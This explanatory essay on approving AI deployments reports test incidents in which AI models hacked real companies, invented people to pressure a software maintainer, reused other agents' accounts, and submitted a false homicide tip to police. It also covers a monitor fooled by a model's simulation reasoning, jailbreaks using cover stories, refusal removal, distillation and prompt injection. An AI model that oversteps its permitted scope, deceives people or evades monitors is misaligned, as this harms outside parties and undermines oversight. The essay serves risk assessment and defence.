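Anthropic first judged that these incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, which arguably had good reason to treat everything they found as part of the exercise. In September, it revised that judgement and now thought that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been reckless in pursuing their task. It also admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed.

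The change followed experiments in which staff restarted Mythos 5 partway through the recorded run and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the environment was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated replication, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. Anthropic is cautious about these rates because the models wrote before acting, correctly this time, that they were in a simulation.

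Monitoring may not be a separate safeguard, because a monitor can fail in the same case as the model it checks. Anthropic tested several monitors on the recorded incidents. Its new live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught the behaviour. But a monitor that reviews a model's written reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case, because that reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated.

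The first search had also missed a set of transcripts that included a fourth break-in, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It paused its cyber tests and set conditions for every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards:

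- The environment has no internet access by default, and testers verify this before each evaluation begins.
- Testers confirm that the task has a solution, since agents often look for other routes when it doesn't.
- The prompt states which targets and actions are within scope.
- A monitor watches the run live, alerts a person and ends the exercise if the model leaves that scope.

Anthropic also changed how it words limits in prompts, which should now contain instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims like "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies if somebody leaves a connection open by mistake, whereas the claim becomes false and may encourage the model to treat real systems as fictional.

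Other developers had similar trouble. In August, CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* reported that Meta had confirmed an incident. Google confirmed that Gemini had entered three companies' systems during tests, according to The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026). According to a commentary by Sibenco, the Meta case, Anthropic's July cases and a second OpenAI case all happened in Irregular's test environment. If that is right, three competing developers depended on the same supplier for the same safeguard. Each could have discovered the problem by trying to reach an outside website from the test machine.

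### When the testers had opened the connection on purpose

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave models internet access in its test because real attackers have it, and AISI wanted to measure what the models could do under similar conditions. AISI ran the test 122 times across seven models in late July, with some safety filters off. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 actions outside the permitted scope. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of the ten runs to Mythos 5, which was used in 43 runs. The tenth was one of 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol.

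In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. The volunteer recognised the code as malicious and rejected it. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but acknowledged that several cases came close to causing harm and that human vigilance had prevented it.

Another agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found the messages and reused that agent's accounts and materials. AISI had set up the runs separately, but they could all reach the same public website, which connected them in a way that a diagram of the test would not have shown.

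Several of AISI's assumptions turned out to be wrong. It had expected agents to use the internet to download tools. It had considered the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because that had seemed unnecessary for models with alignment training. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to conclude that the task had no permitted solution. This helps to explain the behaviour, but some agents went beyond what was permitted even when they had the instructions they needed.

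Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test as a simulation. Mythos 5 frequently went ahead with an attack even in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other providers, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5. If a deployer asks an agent whether it may change a stranger's bank details, a correct answer shows that the agent can state the rule, but it is poor evidence that the agent will follow it.

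UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. By 1 October it had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and changed how it designs tests, and could resume most of the paused tests, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Staff now have to justify internet access, which used to be the default. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) gives the principle behind these changes, which is that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

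### A form on a police website

Anthropic has argued that the behaviour in its July cases is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks Claude to attack anything. Events it disclosed in October partly support this. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude working around restrictions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. Claude submitted sensitive forms, reached data behind a fee or an access token, and ran commands on a server. Anthropic considers these actions much less severe than the earlier break-ins and found minimal real-world impact. But they show that a model can exceed its instructions even outside a hacking exercise.

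The best-documented case involved Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, which was asked to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and used the tip form to report that it might have seen someone matching the description, although the page contained no description. The site marked the message as spam, and nobody forwarded it to the police, who learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October. The police called the delay unacceptable. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes their reminder that such cases involve "real victims, grieving families".

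Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) explains that Anthropic had forbidden the model to buy anything, open accounts or log in to them, give out personal data or make destructive submissions, but had not ruled out submitting forms. The instructions relied on a list of prohibitions to cover every harmful action, and the list missed this one. A list of permitted actions, such as opening and reading pages, would have excluded submitting the form even if nobody had thought of it, provided the browser software enforced the list.

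This case also shows how easily an approver can misjudge a permission. A web browser looks like a tool for reading, but combined with one of a language model's most ordinary abilities, writing two plausible sentences, it was enough to send false evidence to a murder inquiry. If the electricity company adds the browser to the tools whose effects it can't reverse, the number of pairs it should examine first rises from 13 to 18.

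Anthropic notified the agencies involved and began changing its training. It also switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably detects this kind of behaviour.

### A test needs its own approval

In each of these cases, people had connected a model to real systems before anyone approved it for use there, because they thought of the work as testing. That made little difference to the strangers whose systems the models entered. Tests beyond the approved use can be more dangerous than the deployment they are meant to inform, because testers remove safeguards, add tools and encourage the model to keep trying. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) likewise warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development.

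A test of this kind is therefore a deployment, and somebody should approve it as one. In *Securing AI testing environments* (November 2026), the Australian Signals Directorate asks senior leaders who authorise cyber tests of AI to work out beforehand how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access, to issue credentials that expire quickly, and to rehearse an emergency shutdown. It also warns against relying only on prompts or the model's built-in safeguards.

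A sealed test may underestimate what a real attacker could achieve, which is a good reason to open a connection for some tests but not all. The approver can ask what a real connection would reveal that a simulated one would not, and whether someone who can stop the run will be watching.

The Singapore Consensus's companion report on agents sets out ten principles. Under the fourth, validated deployment, the criteria for release should be stricter the more autonomous the system is, the more sensitive its domain and the more it can reach. Bengio and colleagues note that the evidence behind the ten principles varies, and that research on systems with several agents is still at an early stage.

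By these criteria, an agent that drafts replies for an employee to check needs fairly little evidence. One that pays refunds by itself needs more, and one that can also change bank details for every customer needs more still. The July tests would have ranked above all three. In Anthropic's incidents, the agents worked on hacking tasks for 10 to 34 hours at a time and could reach the whole internet.

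The electricity company plans something much more modest, a trial in a copy of its payment software with invented customers. It should still check that the copy is separate from the real systems. A copied program often keeps its original settings, which may include the address of the real e-mail server and the connection to the bank. Before the agent starts, an engineer can use the copy to try to e-mail a colleague and pay one cent into the company's own account. The trial is not ready to begin if either the e-mail or the payment arrives.

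## What could it do if someone copied it?

The electricity company can delete its test copy of the payment software whenever it likes, but it cannot delete a copy of the billing agent, or of the model inside it, that somebody else holds. People can get such a copy in four ways: stealing the weights, downloading weights that the developer has published, training another model to imitate the original's answers (*distillation*), or rebuilding the whole system in another organisation.

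| How the copy arises | What the copier gets | Safeguards that travel with it | Safeguards that stay behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the weights | The model itself | Trained refusals, until the thief removes them; gaps in the model's knowledge | Filters, monitoring, account bans, recall |
| Open release | The model itself, for anyone who wants it | Trained refusals and gaps in knowledge; a licence that honest users respect | Filters, monitoring, account bans, recall |
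| Distillation | A new model with some of the old one's abilities | Possibly some refusals | Nearly everything else |
| Re-use of the system | Instructions, code and usually access to the same hosted model | The system prompt and the developer's own filters | Limits in the payment software, human reviewers, local monitoring |

Filters, monitoring and account bans work because every request passes through computers that the developer controls. Someone who runs the weights on a private machine avoids these controls, and the developer can't recall the copy or correct its faults. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) describes these losses as permanent. The copy keeps the model's refusals, because training puts them into the weights, but whoever holds the weights can often remove them with further training. When AISI gave hacking tasks to two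 leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai and DeepSeek V4-Pro, safeguards hardly hindered the tests.

Someone who copies a model will probably leave some of its trained behaviors in place. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested whether outsiders could hijack GLM-5.2 while it worked as an agent, for example with instructions hidden in a document. None of the publicly available attacks it tried succeeded. Users have no reason to remove this resistance to hijacking, because it protects them. But someone who wants to misuse the model will want to remove its refusals, which protect other people from the user.

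A copy of a whole system can lose some of the original's safeguards, although this kind of re-use looks the most harmless of the four. Suppose a water company copies the billing agent of an electricity company in the same group. The system prompt is a file, so it is copied too, and the developer's filters still apply if the water company rents the same hosted model. But the 50-euro refund limit is missing, because it is part of the electricity company's payment software. Even if an engineer copies that code, it applies the limit to the total refunds on each bill. If the water company issues one bill per meter, the agent could refund 50 euros per meter, or 1,000 euros for a building with 20 meters. The copy would also lack the employee who reviews larger refunds. The electricity company's approval should therefore state that it doesn't extend to copies.

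When the weights themselves leave the developer's control, an approver needs evidence about the model alone, without filters or refusals.

### OpenAI plays the attacker

In August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Developers of open-weight models had usually reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) object in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that a determined attacker will alter that version before using it.

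The researchers, all at OpenAI, imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure and at least a million dollars' worth of computing. This attacker could not build such a model from scratch but could train an existing one further. The researchers then carried out this further training on the larger gpt-oss model. They first trained it to comply with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to 0% with little loss of general ability. They then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology, where it could use a web browser, and in hacking, where it practised on capture-the-flag exercises.

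To interpret the scores, the team needed to know what help attackers could already get from other models. DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking represented the models anyone could download. OpenAI's o3, a closed model, represented what an attacker might obtain by tricking a hosted service. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below the High level in its safety policy. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

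The extra training improved the biology scores substantially, partly because the model no longer refused to answer. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and scored lower on the other three. On four tests from SecureBio, a non-profit organisation, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. The gains in hacking were within the margin of error, and neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of the five simulated networks without hints.

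OpenAI concluded that publishing gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capabilities of open-weight models but would not substantially advance them. This conclusion contributed to its decision to release the model. Wallace and colleagues treated the scores as one input to that decision, along with threat scenarios and available safeguards.

The comparison has errors in both directions. OpenAI did not give the other open-weight models the same extra training, so attackers could probably have got more out of them than the scores suggest, and gpt-oss may have added even less than it seemed to. But OpenAI may also have underestimated the most gpt-oss could do, because it used fairly small training sets and simple supporting software, and did not try to teach the model the hazardous material it had removed from the original training text.

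A private copy also removes limits on repetition, because the developer can't notice repeated attempts and close the account. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of the professional-level hacking exercises. They note that a well-funded group could make that many attempts when searching open-source code for flaws on its own machines, but someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably could not.

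OpenAI's study describes only what a strong attacker could do in the summer of 2025. The released model will stay available indefinitely, and attackers may be able to do more with it as elicitation methods keep improving.

### Knowledge that a model never acquired

Training a model to refuse mostly leaves its knowledge in place, so a developer may instead try to keep dangerous knowledge out. OpenAI filtered hazardous material from the text it used to train gpt-oss and cut several biology datasets by about half. The cut had no visible effect. OpenAI had trained o4-mini, a model of similar general ability, without the cut, and the two models did about equally well on biology tests once both had stopped refusing.

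O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed much more text from the training data. They trained several fairly small models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, some on the full collection of text and others on a version without biology documents that might help somebody make a weapon. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training, and filtering took less than 1% of the computing. The researchers then acted as attackers by training the models further on the kind of text they had left out.

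The filtered models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps (updates of the weights) and 300 million tokens. Other methods had consistently failed within several hundred steps. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

This is an impressive result, but 300 million tokens are only about one part in 1,800 of the models' original training text. The attacker in OpenAI's study had the resources to train on far more. The researchers also deliberately kept the models weak, training the unfiltered one only until it answered half of a set of four-choice biology questions correctly, when guessing would give a quarter. A much stronger model might infer some of the missing knowledge from the biology left in its training data.

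O'Brien and colleagues also found that a filtered model could use dangerous information supplied in the prompt or through a search tool. A further safeguard helped, but none of the defences they tested withstood an attack that combined supplied information with further training. Filtering is also better at removing facts than skills. A model that repairs software has to understand how software fails, so a developer who removed that ability to stop attackers would also lose many customers.

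Despite these limits, filtering the training data is one of the few safeguards that a thief has to work to undo. If a developer relies on it, an approver can ask how much additional training the safeguard withstood in testing, how large the tested model was, and which tools it had.

### Stealing the weights

A thief avoids most of the cost of building a model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, reports that training GPT-4 cost about 78 million dollars and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly 200 million. Running a model of that generation cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. Besides the weights, a thief needs only computers and the model's architecture, which is easier to steal than the weights and can sometimes be inferred from them.

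RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, including stolen passwords, software flaws, bribery, planted job candidates and armed break-ins. Attackers have used the vast majority of these methods in the real world. Some are cheap, such as a $180 USB cable that gives its owner full remote control of a device. By 2024, at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had leaked irreversibly. RAND bases this on press reports about a model from Meta in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in 2024.

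Because no defence stops everybody, RAND sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and defined a security level for each. According to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, a developer at level 1 can keep out amateurs, level 3 is meant for criminal syndicates and insiders, and level 5 is meant for a state that has made the developer a priority target.

The EU's Code of Practice similarly describes an attacker as a team of about ten professionals who work for several months with up to 1 million euros. This corresponds roughly to RAND's level 3. A developer that can keep out such a team has shown little about whether it could keep out a state. RAND's experts judged that eight of the 38 methods were probably beyond the three weaker classes of attacker but within reach of the stronger ones.

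Both descriptions define an attacker by number of people, time and money, and AI is changing how much ten people can do in several months. In 2024, RAND estimated which attacks were feasible and warned that its estimates might change substantially. Since then, AI models have learned to break into systems without human help. A developer that planned its defences around a team of ten should therefore ask what that team could do with today's models.

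To judge security, it helps an approver to know how many people and programs can read the full weights, whether an outside team has tried to take them, and how soon an alarm would sound if someone began copying out several terabytes. The security level stated in a policy isn't enough. Leading models are so large that a thief can't easily move the weights unnoticed. But their size doesn't help if someone already has a copy elsewhere, and according to the FAR.AI talk, some weights are still on researchers' own laptops.

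The techniques that improve AI systems are even harder to guard. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies the same approach to them and notes that someone can pass some of them on in a brief conversation. A competitor can also copy part of a model's ability through the service sold to customers.

### Training a model on another model's answers

Developers routinely use distillation to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. They collect a large model's answers and train a small one to produce similar answers. A competitor can do the same with answers it has bought, although the terms of service may forbid it.

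In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese companies of copying Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. By Anthropic's count, MiniMax accounted for over 13 million exchanges, Moonshot AI for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. They mainly sought Claude's skills in reasoning, programming and using tools. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

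Sixteen million exchanges across 24,000 accounts come to roughly 700 per account. A busy customer could easily produce that many, so a limit on each account would probably have missed the campaigns. One network of resellers ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed these exchanges with ordinary requests. Anthropic identified the campaigns from patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods and prompts that varied only slightly.

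Anthropic attributes each campaign to its company with high confidence, partly because some account data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. But Anthropic competes with all three companies and uses the episode to argue for limits on chip exports. Lichtenberg (2026), writing in Fortune, describes the accusation as part of a long dispute over where fraud ends and normal industry practice begins. According to Axios's *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), researchers at the security company Graphistry raised a similar suspicion about Z.ai, suggesting that its GLM-5.2 might be a distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to Axios's request for comment.

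Anthropic considers it unlikely that safeguards carry over to a model distilled from Claude. This is plausible, because filters and monitoring stay on Anthropic's computers, and a company that wants a capable model has little reason to train it on refusals. But Anthropic's report includes no test of the finished models, so it doesn't show how much they gained from Claude or which safeguards they lost. Distillation also copies less than stealing the model would, since the imitator gets only the answers it requested.

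A hosted model may therefore be less contained than it looks. If a developer argues that a dangerous ability is acceptable because only vetted customers can use it, they should also estimate how many answers showing that ability someone could collect before the developer noticed.

### What does a copy add?

OpenAI compared gpt-oss with models that people could already download to assess the *marginal risk* of releasing it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argued for this approach in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). An approver assesses how much more harm people could do with the model than they could already do with search engines, existing software and other models, given existing defences. If a model explains only what a library book explains equally well, publishing it adds little risk.

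Comparing a new model with those already available is a sensible correction to studies that list a model's dangerous answers without checking whether they are available elsewhere. But the comparison can mislead when many developers make it one after another. Suppose a model becomes dangerous in some field at a score of 60, and the best open-weight model scores 40. Each developer in turn releases a model that scores 4 points higher than the last, and considers that gain marginal. The fifth release reaches 60. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and recommend that developers also consider absolute risk.

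The baseline for hacking rose quickly in 2026. In June, GLM-5.2 was the most capable open-weight model. CAISI then found that Kimi K3, from Moonshot AI, outperformed it, and by 17 September CAISI ranked Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, first. A developer who compared a new model with the best available one would have used a different standard in June, August and September.

The right baseline also depends on who can use it. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an analysis by Anthropic staff, compares the Chinese model GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish by itself. An exploit is a working method of using a software flaw to break in. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that GLM-5.3 built exploits in 50 of 410 attempts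 and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference small enough to be chance.

GLM-5.3 therefore added almost nothing to the capabilities that already existed, but its release gave a great deal of new capability to people Anthropic would never have allowed to use Mythos Preview. Anthropic had given that model only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Criminals could not simply download it. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against safeguarded Claude models.

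Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August Z.ai delayed publishing the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls. It used the time for a safety evaluation with vetted security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai also added screening of risky requests, monitoring and training to reject malicious tasks. A copy of the weights would include only the training, because the screening and monitoring run outside the model.

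Z.ai argued that small security teams and volunteers who write open-source software should also have advanced tools for defence. Fasano and colleagues accept that the model can help defenders. Blanco also reports that Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, said the feared wave of attacks had not come. By 6 October, more than a month after the release, nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to GLM-5.3. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open-weight models.

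Lambert's observation is good evidence against predictions of immediate disaster, but weaker evidence about harm in general. Attackers rarely disclose which model they used, and RAND notes that the most advanced intrusions usually go undiscovered for years. Anthropic sells models that compete with GLM-5.3, but its finding that GLM-5.3's safeguards are weak fits AISI's experience with earlier open-weight models.

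The time defenders have before an ability spreads matters as much as whether it spreads. In July, AISI estimated that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were 4 to 7 months behind comparable closed models at hacking, compared with a gap of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. It declined to predict whether open-weight models would soon match the large jump Mythos Preview made in April. A newer open-weight model, GLM-5.3, was available to download by the end of August.

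Copies are often cheaper to run as well. At the developers' listed prices, AISI's longest hacking runs cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far in those runs. But on shorter tasks that it and Opus 4.5 always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, so someone with a fixed budget for misuse could attempt about 45 times as many tasks with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

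### Before a release that nobody can undo

Published weights can't be withdrawn, so the evidence has to be complete before anyone approves publication, and it has to stay valid for years. An organisation that can withdraw its product can tolerate being wrong for a while, because monitoring will reveal some mistakes and staff can correct them.

The approver should first ask who played the attacker in testing, which version they tested, and how much money and time they had. A report on what the released version refuses to do doesn't provide this information. The safety margin should be wider than for a hosted model, because the developer can't add restrictions to a copy when a new elicitation technique appears.

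Marginal risk needs to be assessed alongside a fixed limit. Before testing, the developer can set a level of ability above which it will not publish weights, whatever its competitors have released. When equally capable models are already freely available, holding back prevents little harm and denies people useful software. But a developer who goes above the limit should at least have to argue openly for doing so, instead of just pointing to a competitor's recent release.

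It also helps to take every reversible step first. A developer can offer the model as a hosted service, give defenders early access, watch what people do with it and publish the weights months later. Z.ai's two-week wait followed this approach in part, though few organisations can repair their software in two weeks. The approver can ask what result during the waiting period would stop the release. If nobody can name one, the wait only postpones the release.

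Even if the developer plans to keep a model's weights private, the approver should ask what would happen if they leaked. Anyone who had the weights could run the model without the developer's filters, so a model that is acceptable only because of those filters would stop being acceptable if it were stolen.

Even the electricity company could face such a decision. Suppose it trains an open-weight model further on three years of customer conversations, and its trade association then asks it to share the result with 30 other companies. The model might reproduce names and debts from those conversations, and the company could never be sure of getting every copy back. Instead, it can share its instructions, its 200 test questions and the code for the refund stop, once somebody has checked them for customers' details. Each company would then build its own agent and have to approve it.

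## What could it do for people with other aims?

People can use a system for a purpose its approver never considered without having their own copy. A stranger can redirect the billing agent to do their own work while it runs on the electricity company's account, with its filters and logs switched on. Unlike a stolen copy, which loses many of its safeguards, the redirected agent still has them, so the approver needs to know whether they would stop the person redirecting it.

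Four parties could redirect the agent. A user may hide his real aim. An outsider with no access to the agent may plant instructions in a document or web page that it will read, an attack called *prompt injection*. A customer of the developer may insist on uses that the developer excluded. And the organisation that deployed the agent may extend its use from one task to the next without anyone deciding that it should. The examples below are invented.

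| Party | Goal | Skill and resources | Access | Developer's assumption that fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User: a customer's former partner | Find out where she has moved | No technical skill; knows her date of birth and old account number | Customer chat | Users are who they claim to be and want what they say they want |
| Outsider: a fraudster | Divert refunds | Some skill; can post thousands of fake bills | A fake bill that a customer uploads to ask whether it is genuine | Text that the agent reads will inform it, not command it |
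| Developer's customer: the electricity company | Rank households by ability to pay, which the developer's terms forbid | Engineers and a budget | System prompt, tools and data | Customers will accept and keep to the terms |
| Deployer: the company's managers | Pick homes to inspect for meter tampering | None needed | Authority to change the task | The use will stay the one that somebody tested |

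The former partner would pose little challenge to a security engineer, but he knows things about the victim that no engineer would. The managers can order any safeguard removed, so they don't have to get past it.

### From a person to a path

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) offers a method for working through such a list. This voluntary guidance, known as NIST AI 800-1, mainly addresses developers of powerful general-purpose models. The institute, now called CAISI, released a first draft in July 2024 and revised it after more than 70 experts commented. Consultation on the second draft closed in March 2025, and the latest entry in Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* lists the agency as processing the responses. Approvers can use the method, but they should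 cite the guidance as a draft.

The method starts with a *threat profile*, which records who might misuse the model, for what task, in what way, and how harm would follow. The developer then lists every step leading to the harm and marks where the model helps. The former partner would open a chat in the customer's name, pass the identity check, get the agent to reveal the new address, and go there. The agent helps most at the third step. If it can't read addresses, the attempt fails there, however persuasive he is.

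Next, a red team tests whether the safeguards hold against this person. The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends giving the team at least as much information as the attacker would have and comparing its expertise, resources and time with his. If the team has less of any of these, the developer can compensate by making its task easier, for example by splitting it into parts or granting more access. Here the testers need the dates of birth and old account numbers of invented customers, and they should include someone who can play a worried relative. Their task must also be no harder than the attacker's, or their failure to get past the safeguards will be falsely reassuring.

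The *residual risk* is the risk that remains after the safeguards. Suppose 400 impostors contact the agent in a year, and half of them know enough to pass the identity check. The red team has tried 60 times to get an address and failed every time. By the same calculation as for the 300 failed attempts, the agent might disclose an address up to 5% of the time. That would be up to 10 disclosures a year, and one of them could lead to violence.

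Under the draft, the company should estimate the risk that the model adds, so it should compare this figure with what happens already. If the same 200 well-informed impostors would otherwise have telephoned, and call-centre staff would have given 3% of them an address, six disclosures would have happened anyway. But an agent that answers at night and never sounds suspicious may attract more impostors. With 1,000 of them, the upper estimate rises to 25. The institute suggests a margin of safety to allow for attackers who learn, and a larger one where the harm is severe or the estimate uncertain. Both conditions apply here, and removing the agent's access to addresses takes far less effort than arguing over whether 10 or 25 disclosures are acceptable.

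Critics of the drafts wanted the profiles to draw on more kinds of knowledge. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an American civil liberties group, asked the institute to recommend using independent experts, including social scientists, at every stage, because employees have an interest in the outcome. A caseworker at a women's shelter, for example, would think of the former partner first, while a team of programmers might never think of him. The group also wanted monitoring methods that protect users' privacy, because people type sensitive things into a chat.

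The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) asked that the first draft distinguish predictable risks from those that depend on context, address misuse that spreads through networks of agents, and include a way to report incidents. The second draft includes incident reporting. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) requested five further changes, starting with risk thresholds. Thresholds would matter to an approver because the draft lets each organisation set its own risk tolerance. Two companies could both estimate 10 disclosures a year, and one could approve the agent while the other refused.

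The guidance covers only deliberate misuse that harms public safety, so it fits the user and the outsider better than the other two parties, who may be acting lawfully and with good intentions. An approver can still write down the other two's goals and access. But a red team can't test a safeguard against someone who is entitled to switch it off, so the approver needs to establish who has that power and who would notice if they used it.

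### Spies who said they were testers

In November 2025, Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, an account of a campaign it had detected in mid-September. Anthropic attributed the campaign with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A few of the intrusions succeeded.

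The operators claimed to be employees of legitimate security firms doing defensive testing. Such firms do break into their clients' systems with permission. An authorised tester and a spy may send the same request, but the tester has a contract with the target's owner, which the model cannot see. Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful requests, but that training helps only if the model has some sign that a request is harmful.

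Anthropic estimated that Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six decision points in each campaign. Claude also made mistakes that hindered the spies, such as reporting credentials that didn't work and presenting public information as secret discoveries. Some security researchers objected that Anthropic had published no technical evidence that others could use to check its account, so the percentages are one company's estimate. However, Anthropic had little to gain from admitting that a foreign state had misused its product.

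This case weakens a common kind of evidence for approval, the rate at which a model refuses openly malicious hacking requests. Even a 99% refusal rate has almost no bearing on how the model would respond to a spy with a plausible story. A more useful test is to give the red team a cover story and check whether anything outside the conversation would catch the misuse. In this campaign the agent made thousands of requests, often several per second, a pace no human tester could sustain. Anthropic banned the accounts as it identified them and notified affected organisations.

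A developer can also check an applicant's purpose before granting access, as Anthropic did in 2026 when it gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders. Such checks keep out some honest people, especially volunteers and small firms without paperwork. The electricity company has an easier job because its customers can prove who they are by logging in, so the system doesn't have to accept anything they type in the chat as proof.

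### Instructions inside a document

The outsider doesn't need an account or a cover story, because his text reaches the agent when somebody else asks the agent to read it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre explains why it is hard to stop an agent from treating such text as instructions. In SQL injection, an older attack on databases, hostile data also passes for a command, but programmers can prevent that by keeping commands and data apart. A language model doesn't separate them, because it receives the company's instructions and a sentence in an uploaded bill as the same kind of input. Training it to favour the instructions makes attacks succeed less often but doesn't stop them. The centre doubts that anyone will ever fully eliminate the problem and advises designers to limit the damage instead.

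Measured attack success rates depend heavily on the setting. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report published with the model in February 2026, shows no successful attacks in a coding environment, even after 200 attempts and without extra safeguards. When the model operated a computer through its screen and used extended reasoning, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, attackers succeeded at least once in 78.6% of cases, or 57.1% with the extra safeguards.

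If those attempts had been independent, a rate of 17.8% would have meant an 86% chance of success within 10 attempts and near certainty within 200. The reported figure is lower, which suggests that the model resisted in some scenarios however often the attacker tried, and gave way quickly in others. An average therefore doesn't show whether the planned deployment resembles the scenarios where the model resisted, which is what an approver most needs to know. Newer models have replaced Opus 4.6 and may do better. CAISI's finding that no publicly available attack hijacked GLM-5.2 is also encouraging, but a fraudster may use an unpublished attack.

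Suppose the fraudster posts his fake bill to 10,000 households, and 200 of them upload it to ask whether it is genuine. He has then made 200 attempts through customers who were being careful, without contacting the company himself. The company cannot block his account because he does not have one.

The company can design the system so that a successful attack gains the attacker little. One copy of the model reads uploaded documents and has no tools. It may return only one of three answers (genuine, not genuine or unsure), and ordinary software rejects anything else. The billing agent receives that answer but never sees the document, so an instruction hidden in the document can't order a refund. The instruction might still turn "not genuine" into "genuine", which could cost a customer money, so an employee should confirm each "genuine" before the customer hears it.

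### Uses that the developer had excluded

A customer can also openly demand other uses. In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Anthropic's terms forbade using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on a later court opinion, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and demanded agreement by the 27th. Tom's Hardware valued the threatened contract at $200 million.

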